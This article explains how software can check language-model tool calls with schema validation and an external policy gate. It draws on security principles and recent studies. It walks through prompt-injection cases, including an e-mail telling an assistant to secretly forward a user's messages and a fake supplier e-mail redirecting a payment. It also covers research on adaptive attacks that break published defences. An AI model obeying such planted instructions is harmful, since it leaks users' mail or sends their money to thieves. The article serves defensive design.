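# Two-gate validation of model outputs: schema checks and permission checks outside the model

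## What are the two gates, and where do they stand?

Two-gate validation is a way of controlling software that acts on the output of a large language model, a program that generates text in response to an input. Developers now build many of these models into agents, programs that pass a model's output to other software, which can then send an e-mail, delete a file or pay a bill. In a two-gate design, the software around the model checks the output twice before anything happens. A schema gate checks whether the output has the right form, with the declared fields, types and ranges. A policy gate then checks whether the rules in force permit the action in the current situation. The policy gate is needed because a correctly formed payment order can still send money to a thief.

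### How model text becomes an action

A language model returns text, and another program has to act on that text to move money or open a file. Developers usually arrange this through function calling, also known as tool calling, which OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes in five steps. First, the application sends the model a request with a list of available tools, such as one for looking up the weather or issuing a refund. Second, the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Third, the application runs the function. Fourth, it sends the output back to the model in a second request. Fifth, the model returns either a final answer or more tool calls. This loop can run many times in one task, and a single response can contain several calls.

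The application gives each tool a name, a short description of its purpose and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values a message may contain. In OpenAI's weather example, the schema has a location field, which must be a text string, and a units field, which must be either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The schema is included in the model's input, where it influences what the model writes. The application can also check the finished call against the same schema.

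The application runs the function. In *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, an Aalto University course text, the application inspects and validates the request before it executes anything. Both gates belong at this point, after the model's reply and before the function runs.

Real Python's *function calling* distinguishes client-side tools, which run in the calling application, from server-side tools, which run on the model provider's infrastructure and usually return their results in the same response. An application that uses a server-side tool may therefore learn of a call only after the tool has run, when the application's own gates can no longer stop it. Either the provider has to check such a call or the application has to avoid the tool.

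### Who is asking, and what they may do

Every action an agent takes has a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it draws on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the word more broadly, for any entity whose identity, authority or accountability matters to a tool call. It arranges these entities in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the services being called. In this scheme too, legitimate authority starts with the human, and it should narrow as it passes down the layers.

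Authentication and authorisation are different checks on a principal. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation concerns what that party may do. NIST's entry for *authorization* gives several senses, two of which are easy to confuse here. One is a standing privilege, such as an account's right to use the payments system, and the other is the process of verifying that a particular requested action is approved for a particular entity. The policy gate performs this second, per-request check. An agent can hold a valid credential for the payments system and still lack permission for the payment it has just proposed.

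The simplest written form of permission is an allow-list, a list of what the rules permit; anything not on it is refused. NIST's *allowlist* describes it as a documented list of specific elements that a policy decision allows. The elements can be tools, payees, internet domains or file folders. A list of tools gives much weaker protection than a list of payees, because a list of tools alone would let an agent with access to the payment tool pay anyone.

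Agents also read text from people who are not their principals. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a model's input, often in a document it reads, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the documentation for a commercial product that checks tool calls, gives a typical example. Jordan asks an agent to read new e-mails each morning and process what it can. Sasha sends an e-mail with "instructions for assistants" to forward every incoming message to an outside address without alerting the user. Jordan's request and Sasha's instructions are now in the same input, and the model may call the e-mail tool as Sasha instructed. Authentication does not stop the call, because it comes from Jordan's own agent.

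In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running. Recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger more than recorded losses.

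### The path of a call

A call that completes the whole path goes through six steps. Most calls skip the approval step.

| Step | What it receives | What it returns | On refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The user's request, the tool definitions, text from documents and earlier tool results | A tool call | No call, so nothing runs |
| Schema gate | The tool call as the model wrote it | The same call as typed data | An error goes back to the model, which may try again |
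| Policy gate | The typed call, the principal's identity, trusted records and the rules | Permit, deny, or a requirement for approval | The call stops, and the model or a person receives notice |
| Approval, where the rules require it | The call with its actual values | A person's yes or no | The call stops |
| Execution | The checked call and the credentials for the service | A result or an error from the service | The error goes back to the model, and the outcome may be uncertain |
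| Log | The call, each decision and the outcome | A lasting record | Nobody can later trace the action to a principal |

The schema gate comes before the policy gate because a rule such as "no payment above 50,000 dollars" can only be checked against a number. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent that proposes approve_invoice with a vendor and an amount of 1,200,000 dollars. Ordinary code can compare that amount with the limit and refuse. If the model had written "please approve the Acme invoice" as a sentence, another language model would first have to interpret it, since no other kind of program can interpret open-ended language. The article therefore treats a typed call as a precondition for the permission check.

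The policy gate has two parts. The policy engine is a program that evaluates the written rules and returns permit or deny. The enforcement point is where the software holds a call until the engine returns a decision. The model proposes the tool's name and arguments, but the rules, the principal's identity and the reference records must come from sources the model cannot write to. In the design that *Agenra* (2026) describes, the agent may submit calls for execution but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Designers keep this check separate from the model because text that has misled a model can also mislead its judgement of what is allowed. For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends safeguards that contain no language model.

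Nothing should alter the call between the policy gate and the service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that leak private information through tool calls, places its monitor after the model generates the arguments and before the tool runs. The monitor forwards only the arguments it has checked. If it removes or transforms a field, for instance to strip out confidential data, it runs the schema check again because the edit may have left the call malformed.

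A permit does not guarantee a result, because the service may be down or the connection may drop after the request is sent. In *Agenra*, a permitted attempt uses up part of the agent's quota even if nobody knows whether the tool succeeded, and the system rolls nothing back. Similarly, *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, lets an agent use each confirmation only once, so a failed write needs new approval before a retry.

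Designs differ most in what happens after a refusal. O'Reilly's purchasing example discards the action, notifies a human and sends nothing to the payment service. *NOMOS* returns an error that names the rule and the clause behind it, so the agent can plan again. In the experiments in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the model receives the denial and may retry, within a loop of at most three calls. Google Cloud's gateway replaces the proposed call in the model's response with a denial message that includes reasons, so the agent never receives the call. An informative refusal helps an uncompromised agent find a permitted route to the same goal, but it also gives information to an attacker who is steering the model, so every retry should go through both gates from the start.

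The log is the last step in the path. Surapani and colleagues point out that records made after execution support an audit but cannot prevent an irreversible side effect. The records let a person reconstruct who delegated the task, which rule applied and what the gate decided, so refusals are worth keeping as well as permits.

### Where the gates sit in the software

Surapani and colleagues count at least six places where an enforcement point can stand, from a guard next to the model to the permission checks inside the service that carries out the action. They find a recurring trade-off between how much context a gate has and how hard it is to bypass. A gate close to the model can use the user's request and the history of the task, but it is easier to bypass if some code path reaches the tool directly. A gate close to the service is hard to bypass, but it often receives only a valid credential,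 with no record of the task or of the text that led to the call. They therefore recommend layering different checks at different points.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a gate that can run inside the application, in a small proxy program alongside it, or in a central gateway for a whole organisation. The protection is the same in each position if every call with side effects passes through the gate, and if the policy comes from the operator and the model can neither write to it nor influence it. The gate receives the proposed tool, its arguments and trusted context, and returns ALLOW or DENY. It denies any call that no rule permits (default deny), including any call to a tool missing from the policy. It also fails closed, which means it returns DENY if the check itself crashes.

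Common toolkits for building agents supply at most the schema gate by default, and the developer has to add the permission gate. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three restrict which tools an agent can reach, but none by default checks the argument values against a policy and refuses the call when no rule allows them. LangChain's shared tool code checks the shape of the input in common cases and then runs the tool. LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit adds a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards the model's amount and customer unchanged. The audit covers default settings at particular versions, and Stripe's remote service may apply checks that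 its public code does not show.

### A description, and what it describes

"Two-gate" describes this arrangement but isn't a standard name for it. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* also has every action pass two independent checks, but both concern permission. One is whether the action matches the agent's task, and the other is whether company policy allows this principal to take it in this situation. Google Cloud calls its check an "intent gate", and Mellafe Zuvic writes of per-call authorization. Official guidance was at an early stage in 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, put basic questions to the public until April of that year, including how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to bind an agent's identity to the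 human who authorises it.

The name "intent gate" can mislead, because the intent that Google's product examines is the user's, as far as the user's prompt and the conversation reveal it. No policy gate checks what a model was "trying" to do. The test in O'Reilly's article is whether the action is permissible on its face, regardless of why the agent proposed it. Mellafe Zuvic's gate likewise gives the same answer whether an attacker's e-mail or a hidden flaw in the model's training produced the call. Ignoring the reason for a call makes the check tractable, because the gate has to judge only a handful of values and doesn't have to detect deception. It also means that a permit is no evidence that the model was behaving well.

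### An invoice with a new bank account

One example is an accounts assistant, an agent that reads e-mails from a company's suppliers and can call pay_invoice(invoice_id, vendor_id, amount, account). The four arguments identify the invoice, the supplier, the sum in euros and the bank account to pay. The company is the principal. It keeps a vendor register, a database of its suppliers that records a bank account for each.

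Someone sends an e-mail under a supplier's name, writing that the supplier has changed banks and asking for a 2,400-euro invoice to be paid to a new account ending in 99. The vendor register lists an account ending in 11. The model processes the e-mail and emits a pay_invoice call with the right invoice, supplier and amount, but with the account ending in 99.

All four arguments are present, the amount is a number, and the account has the format of an account number. The call also passes authentication, because the assistant is the company's own and presents the company's genuine credentials. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but a message there requests a payment. The payment service authenticates the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the transfer. Although the call is well formed,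 the software should refuse it because nobody at the company has agreed to pay the account ending in 99.

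## What does a schema check establish, and what does it leave open?

The invoice assistant's call to pay the account ending in 99 would pass a schema gate, because every argument has the right form. A pass means that the call fits the tool developer's description. The check is useful because neither the payment code nor the policy gate can work reliably on a call with a missing amount or a misspelled field. But a schema check takes only the call as input, and whether the company wants to make this payment depends on facts outside the call.

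### A schema for pay_invoice

Developers often write tool schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, which is a text format made of named fields and their values. A schema for the payment tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "vendor_id":  { "enum": ["V-101", "V-102", "V-103"] },
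    "amount":     { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000 },
    "account":    { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$" }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "vendor_id", "amount", "account"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The invoice number must be "INV-" followed by six digits. The supplier must be one of three listed codes, the amount must be above zero and no higher than 10,000 euros, and the account must match the general format of an international bank account number. All four fields are required. The last line makes the gate reject a call with any other field, which JSON Schema would accept by default.

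### From text to a checked object

The gate first parses the model's text into a JSON object, and a strict gate refuses the text if it contains anything else. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that received the schema only in the prompt. Of the 1,126 replies that failed validation, 681 began with a Markdown fence, a line of three backticks that marks the start of a code block. Only 48% of the fenced replies passed after the fence was removed. Most of the others contained text longer than the schema allowed, which the original parse error had not shown. A gate that strips fences therefore has to run the complete check on what remains.

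The gate then checks that the required fields are present and that each value has the right type, is within its range and is one of the permitted values if the schema lists them. Validation libraries differ in how strictly they do this. By default, Pydantic, the Python library that Verma used, converts types where it can and ignores fields that the schema does not declare, so the text "2400" would pass as the number 2,400. A payment tool needs stricter settings. An undeclared field does no harm if the gate drops it, but it may take effect if the original text reaches a service that accepts the field.

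If a schema declares a field only as a string, the gate can check very little about its value. *SilentProbe* (2026) reports four calls to a commercial people-search service that all returned a success code. One call used the job level "vice_president", which is not in the service's vocabulary, and found nobody. Two others gave a company-size range in the wrong format, which the service discarded without a warning. Both returned the same 160,884 records, mostly from companies of the wrong size. A list of permitted values and a pattern for the range would have caught these errors before the calls went out.

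The schema gate should also handle omitted arguments. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) defines an argument's effective value as the value in the call or, if the call omits it, the default in the schema. If the schema has no default, the server determines the value. If pay_invoice had an optional currency field that defaulted to euros, and a call omitted it, the schema gate should write "EUR" into the object before passing it on, so that the policy gate can check the currency the payment will use.

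Next, the gate converts the values to canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each value. JSON allows 2400, 2400.0 and 2.4e3 for the same amount, and a program could store all of them as 240,000 cents. The conversion matters more for file paths. If a rule permits writing only in the "reports" folder but checks only the beginning of the path, it will accept "reports/../payroll.csv", which leads out of the folder. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CXI, a system that ties permission for an argument to the argument's source. Its trusted code first resolves each path against a fixed snapshot of the files and also puts recipients and web addresses into canonical form.

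Finally, the gate should pass on the parsed object and discard the original text. Otherwise, if a call has two account fields, the gate may check the last one while the payment service uses the first. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) documents a related problem in coding agents, where several programs parse a command again before it runs. In Claude Code, a wrapper around the command shell truncated arguments and collapsed pairs of backslashes. In Qwen Code on Windows, commands ended at their first line break. Routing the Claude Code commands through a file reduced altered calls from 143 to zero.

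### Constrained decoding

A provider can use constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing a malformed call, instead of checking the call once it is finished. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it scores every token in its vocabulary before each choice. As *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, the provider compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at each point in the output. The software masks all other tokens before the next one is chosen. After the field name "amount" and its colon, for example, the model can write a digit but not "approximately".

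Constrained decoding greatly improves the form of the output. In *The Format Tax* (2026), which tested six models on three reasoning benchmarks, it raised the share of validly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of correct answers went from 57.3% to 55.7%. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a model had to decide whether an agent's actions were authorised. It returned no usable decision in 125 of 160 cases, and only 10 of 80 permitted tasks went through. With constrained decoding and the same instructions, 71 of the 80 went through. The grammar supplied only "types and output fields, not permission rules", so the gain came from making the answers readable by software.

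### How often does output match the schema?

Without constrained decoding, compliance varies widely between models. In Verma's 3,997 attempts, the failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrapped every first attempt in a code fence. The overall failure rate of 28.2% is largely due to this fencing and drops to 9.3% without Haiku.

Compliance rates were higher with providers' own schema modes, on a different set of tasks. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had models extract data from 2,761 web-page samples, using schemas people had written for real projects. A GPT-5.6 model complied with the schema in 98.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3%. On the 32 most complex schemas, the GPT-5.6 rate fell to 84.4%.

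The Claude figure needs some care because 1,704 of its 2,760 completed calls did not use the schema mode. When the provider rejected a request, the test program retried it with ordinary JSON output. Most of these rejections came from a limit of 20 grammar compilations per minute, but 245 were due to the schema itself, which was usually too large or used an unsupported feature. Among the calls that got a clear answer, the provider rejected the schema in 4.5% of those with the simplest schemas and 91% of those with the most complex. An application with a similar fallback would lose constrained decoding on complex schemas, where it needs it most, and could miss the resulting errors unless it validated the output.

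This is one reason for the receiving program to check every call, even when the provider promises conforming output. *ExtractBench* reports that each of the three providers it tested supports only part of JSON Schema. *DConstrain* (2026), a constrained-decoding system for models that fill in a text over several passes, failed on 18.6% of the schemas in its test set. Unsupported keywords were the most common cause, and other schemas exceeded limits on memory or time. Libraries that accept the same schema may also interpret it differently. According to *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), they have no shared standard, even for where spaces may appear.

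Some checks need program code. Verma's pipeline, for instance, tests whether the number of entities a model reports matches the length of its list, and whether the "primary" entity is on that list. Pydantic can run such checks on a finished reply, but Verma notes that JSON Schema cannot express them, so a decoder working from the schema cannot enforce them.

### Repair and retry

When a call fails the check, the software can correct it or return it to the model. Automatic correction is attractive because it raises success rates. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes middleware, code that sits between the model and the tool, which corrects argument names, converts types and unwraps nested JSON before the call reaches its function. On a function-calling benchmark, improved prompts alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, and adding the middleware brought the total gain to 14.2 points.

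Renaming "expression" to "math_expression" is harmless in a calculator, but in a payment tool the same kind of repair can determine the amount or the recipient. If the model writes 2,400 as "2.400", as a German supplier would, a type converter may turn it into 2.4. Filling a missing account field with the latest account number in the conversation would be worse, because that number may come from the fraudulent e-mail. The repaired call would pass the schema gate even though nobody at the company had chosen the account.

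Repair is riskiest for authority-bearing arguments, which decide whom or what a call affects. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) recommends asking for clarification instead of automatically repairing a safety-critical field that is wrong. Santos-Grueiro's gate refuses a call if a repair has changed an authority-bearing argument, and the system must generate that argument again. Repairing other fields is more defensible, as long as the result goes back through the gate. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) takes this approach and sets a fixed limit on the number of repairs.

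Returning a failed call to the model often works but can be slow. Verma's pipeline had three steps and allowed up to three retries at each, and 948 of 973 runs finished. Haiku 4.5 used more than nine attempts per completed run. The feedback was part of the problem. Of the retry messages, 32.2% reported only a parse error when the reply also broke the schema, so the model received the schema error late or not at all. Verma suggests removing the code fence and validating the contents before writing the retry message, but did not test whether this helps.

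A retry can also produce a dangerous value. If the assistant does not have the supplier's account number, the message "account is required" may lead the model to invent one or copy the one in the e-mail. The model needs a permitted way to report missing information, as in Li's test, where "needs clarification" is one of the valid answers. Some errors should end the process immediately. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming guide from a workflow software company, allows three attempts in general but no retry after an authentication or permission error from the model's provider.

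### Valid output with the wrong content

Li's study shows that an output can match its schema and still get the transaction wrong. It tested four models on 300 invented restaurant orders, each with a known right answer, with and without a provider's schema mode, for 2,400 calls in total. In schema mode, every output matched the schema. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders right, and the weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0%. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen3-30B-A3B ordered avocado in both. In 41.7% of cases, Gemma accepted an order that should not have gone to the kitchen, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy.

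The menu was small and three of the four models were weak by current standards, so the error rates are weak evidence about any particular restaurant. But a similar gap appears in larger models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text, document scans and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema in 99.3% of cases but gave the exact expected value for only 79.8% of the fields. The scoring is harsh, since "United States" counts as an error where the answer key has "American". Even so, a schema check for a string cannot distinguish a correct nationality from an incorrect one.

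### A test with hostile text

Those errors were accidental. Santos-Grueiro used 192 cases about software-development agents to examine what happens when an attacker can write some of the text that an agent reads. Such agents read bug reports and build logs that outsiders can influence, and they can change code or run commands. The study compared a model with no schema, a model whose output had to fit a schema, and the full CXI system. The table gives each result as a proportion from 0 to 1.

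| Measure | No schema | Schema only | CXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-writable text determined an authority-bearing argument | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Use of malicious endpoints | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Admission of benign calls | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unauthorised execution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

An endpoint is the tool or service that carries out an action, and the second row covers calls to a malicious one. Admission of benign calls is the proportion of legitimate calls that got through. Unauthorised execution means that an argument, a call or the effect of a call reached a tool without the authority it needed.

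The schema check ended the use of malicious endpoints, probably because the permitted format left no way to name one, and it let all the benign calls through. However, unauthorised execution stayed at 1.000. The attacker's text could still supply values for calls to legitimate tools, and a schema check accepts those calls as readily as benign ones.

Santos-Grueiro built both the synthetic cases and the system that did best on them. Santos-Grueiro fixed the task, the attacker-writable sources and the expected outcome of each case before scoring any output, which prevents later adjustment of the answers but does not make the cases typical of real use. Results of exactly 0 or 1 across 192 cases also suggest that each case isolates one mechanism. The comparison is good evidence that a schema does not block this kind of attack, but it does not show how often a company should expect one. In a smaller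 check in the same paper, with 48 episodes in an isolated test environment, the schema-only condition admitted all six unsafe actions, as did the condition with no gate.

### Source, occasion and executable text

The failures that remain after a schema check fall into three groups, and they need different remedies.

In the invoice example, the account ending in 99 is a valid value from the wrong source. The same problem can occur in a field that records whether a manager has agreed to a change. "Approved" is a valid entry, but an attacker can put it in a build log, and the model may copy it from there.

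A valid call can also be made at the wrong time. Suppose the company paid the genuine invoice on Monday, to the account ending in 11, and a reminder on Thursday leads the assistant to repeat the call. Every argument is correct and comes from the company's own records, but the company pays twice. Retries and scheduled tasks can cause similar duplicates. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, four models with public weights wrote 240 complete action proposals, all of which the software could parse. They included 45 unauthorised arguments and 16 unauthorised calls, which the CXI gate then stopped.

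The remaining group consists of text fields whose content another program executes. A schema gate treats an SQL database command as a string, whether it reads one invoice or deletes the whole table. It treats shell commands and patches (files of changes to source code) the same way. A length limit or a pattern helps little, because the effect depends on the program that interprets the text. Desktop Commander, for example, is a tool server that runs commands on a user's computer. Ameur and colleagues found that version 0.1.35 added an argument that lets the model choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A rule written for one shell could then no longer determine what a given command would do.

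Developers can often avoid free-form commands by offering a narrower tool, such as get_invoice(invoice_id), in which trusted code writes the query and the model supplies only the invoice ID. Where an agent needs to write code, the check has to cover the code's effect. In Santos-Grueiro's design, this means parsing an SQL statement and comparing what it would write with a permitted set, or working out exactly which files a patch would change. The approval then applies only to that effect.

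### Would a tighter schema be enough?

A stricter schema could block the fraudulent payment in the example without any policy engine. JSON Schema can make the permitted values of one field depend on another, so the schema could accept supplier V-101 only with the account ending in 11. A schema is a sensible place for rules that are the same for every caller and every occasion, such as a general cap of 10,000 euros.

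A schema check cannot enforce rules about who requested a call or what the agent read before making it, because validation depends only on the schema and the call. Suppose a clerk may order payments of up to 1,000 euros and the finance director up to 10,000. A call to pay 2,400 euros looks the same whichever of them requested it, so any fixed schema must either block the director or admit the clerk. Adding a requested_by field would not solve this, since the model would fill it in and could copy the director's name from an e-mail. Similarly, a call prompted by a stranger's message can be identical to one that follows the user's own instruction, in which case both get the same validation result.

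The developer could instead generate a new schema for each request, with a maximum of 1,000 euros whenever the clerk is asking. This can work, but the program that sets the maximum must establish who is asking and look up that person's rights. To prevent double payment, it must also check whether the invoice is still open. The program then does the policy gate's job and records its decision in the schema. If the rules depend on what the agent has read, the program must also produce a new schema after every e-mail. With constrained decoding, frequent changes could run into compilation limits like the one Brach and colleagues encountered.

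A list of permitted values protects the company only while the list stays the same. Many agents use tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and the server's operator can change a tool's schema after the user has approved it. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 schema changes that kept all old calls valid. Of these, 412 also allowed new values or fields, and the researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an authority-bearing argument. They surveyed eight client programs and security scanners and found none that asked for fresh approval when a schema widened, although they could not determine how two of them behaved. A few servers accounted for most of the changes to authority-bearing arguments, so the figures do not show how common such changes are across MCP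 servers in general. Still, a company that relies on a list of permitted values in someone else's schema should keep its own copy and review any change before the agent uses the new version.

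## Why should permission be decided outside the model?

Rules that depend on who is asking, or on what the agent has just read, do not fit in a fixed schema. The easiest place to put them is the model's prompt. In the invoice example, the company could add "Pay only the account that the vendor register lists for the supplier" to the accounts assistant's instructions. The model may follow that rule almost every time, but the fraudulent e-mail is also part of its input and can affect whether it does.

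### One channel for rules and hostile text

When the assistant processes the e-mail, its model receives the company's rule, the user's request and the e-mail as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around each part, and providers train models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and other text in the sequence can weaken the model's learned response to them.

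In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add this boundary. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

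A little notation makes the difference between the two kinds of rule exact. Let r be the rule in the prompt, u the user's request, e the e-mail and c the call that the model proposes. The model draws c from a probability distribution P(c | r, u, e). Adding r makes a forbidden call less likely, and good training makes it less likely still. But e also shapes the distribution, and whoever writes e can look for a text that makes the forbidden call likely again. A rule in code works on different inputs:

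```
if call.account != register[call.vendor_id]:
    deny
```

This check depends only on the call and the vendor register. An e-mail can change which call the model proposes, but not the check's result for a call that pairs supplier V-101 with the account ending in 99. A developer can confirm this by reading two lines of code, whereas testing can't establish the same for the rule in the prompt because no set of tests can cover every possible e-mail. However, the guarantee covers only the account number, and it holds only if the register is correct and every payment goes through the check.

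### The reference monitor

Security engineers met a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of these users could write and run their own programs, and one of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The check works even if the program is untrustworthy and its reason for requesting a file is unknown. In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, and each tool call is an attempt to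 use a resource.

The panel required that the checking mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A rule in a prompt does not meet the requirement of always being invoked. Every request includes the rule, but no separate step applies it before a call goes out. It influences the output along with the rest of the prompt, and nobody can tell from a log whether the model took it into account. A rule in code runs on every call if the enforcement point is the only route to the tool. Developers can easily break that condition. If the assistant can also run arbitrary commands and read the key to the payment service, it can pay the account ending in 99 without calling pay_invoice.

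Anderson gives an example of such a gap in a commercial computer, the Honeywell 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system's code ran. The whole operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify as the monitor, and several test teams had already broken into it. The panel thought a narrower system on similar hardware could be reasonably secure if users could only query a database and not write programs. By the same reasoning, an agent with four well-defined tools is much easier to control than one with a command line.

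A rule in a prompt also has trouble meeting the requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. An attacker may be unable to delete the rule, but the model's computation has to enforce it, and the attacker's text is part of the input to that computation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the same weakness in hardware. A special register can hold the limits of the memory a program may use, but it protects nothing if the program can change those limits, so only a trusted supervisor program may change them. A rule in code is tamper-proof if neither the model nor any of its tools can modify the rule, the program that evaluates it or the records used in the evaluation.

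The mechanism must be small so that engineers can inspect it line by line. Inspection is necessary because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, ordinary users do not try forbidden things, so a mistake that allows one can go unnoticed for a long time. The two-line account check is short enough to inspect this way. A language model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no one can inspect them to confirm that the model will apply a payment rule in every case.

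### Every call, every time

Saltzer and Schroeder extend the first of Anderson's requirements into the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers normal operation, start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and caution about reusing earlier answers to save time. Suppose the gate permits a payment to supplier V-101 on Monday and stores that decision, but the company blocks the supplier on Tuesday because of a dispute. If the gate reuses Monday's decision on Wednesday, it will let a payment go to a blocked supplier. Scheduled tasks and calls by sub-agents also need their own checks, because developers may think of them as continuations of something the gate has already approved.

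OWASP applied the principle to language models in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition of its risk list. It advised developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out an action instead of relying on a model to decide, and to validate every request against policy. OWASP used "excessive agency" to mean the weakness that lets a model's faulty output cause damage, whether the fault comes from an attack, an ambiguous prompt or a poor model. It traced the weakness to tools with more functions than the task needs, excessive permissions on other systems, and high-impact actions that nobody independently verifies. Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the list that OWASP (2026) published in August, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

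### The confused deputy

Complete mediation can still fail if the system checks the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

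The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when the operators added the permission. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both its operators and its user, but no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. The accounts assistant likewise combines the company's authority to pay with an account number from a stranger's e-mail.

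Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file. This works because a compiler is an ordinary program that can be relied on to use the user's token for the user's output. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because no comparable fix keeps the model itself from mixing up the parties it serves. Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use of a language model.

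David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Software around the model has to enforce this. For the accounts assistant, the rule would stop the fraud, since a stranger has no right to make payments from the company's account. But it would also stop most of the assistant's legitimate work, because genuine invoices come from outsiders too. A company that wants to keep the assistant needs more specific rules about which values an outsider's text may supply.

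Such rules can cause problems as they accumulate. Hardy recalls that the operating system's test for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. A policy gate that collects exceptions this way would eventually be too complicated to verify, even though it is written in code.

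### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Hostile text could defeat a rule in a prompt, and how often it does so in practice depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit if such defences worked.

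Developers had usually tested these defences against a fixed collection of known attack texts, or with general-purpose attack software given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to succeed and let it revise its attempts based on the results. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

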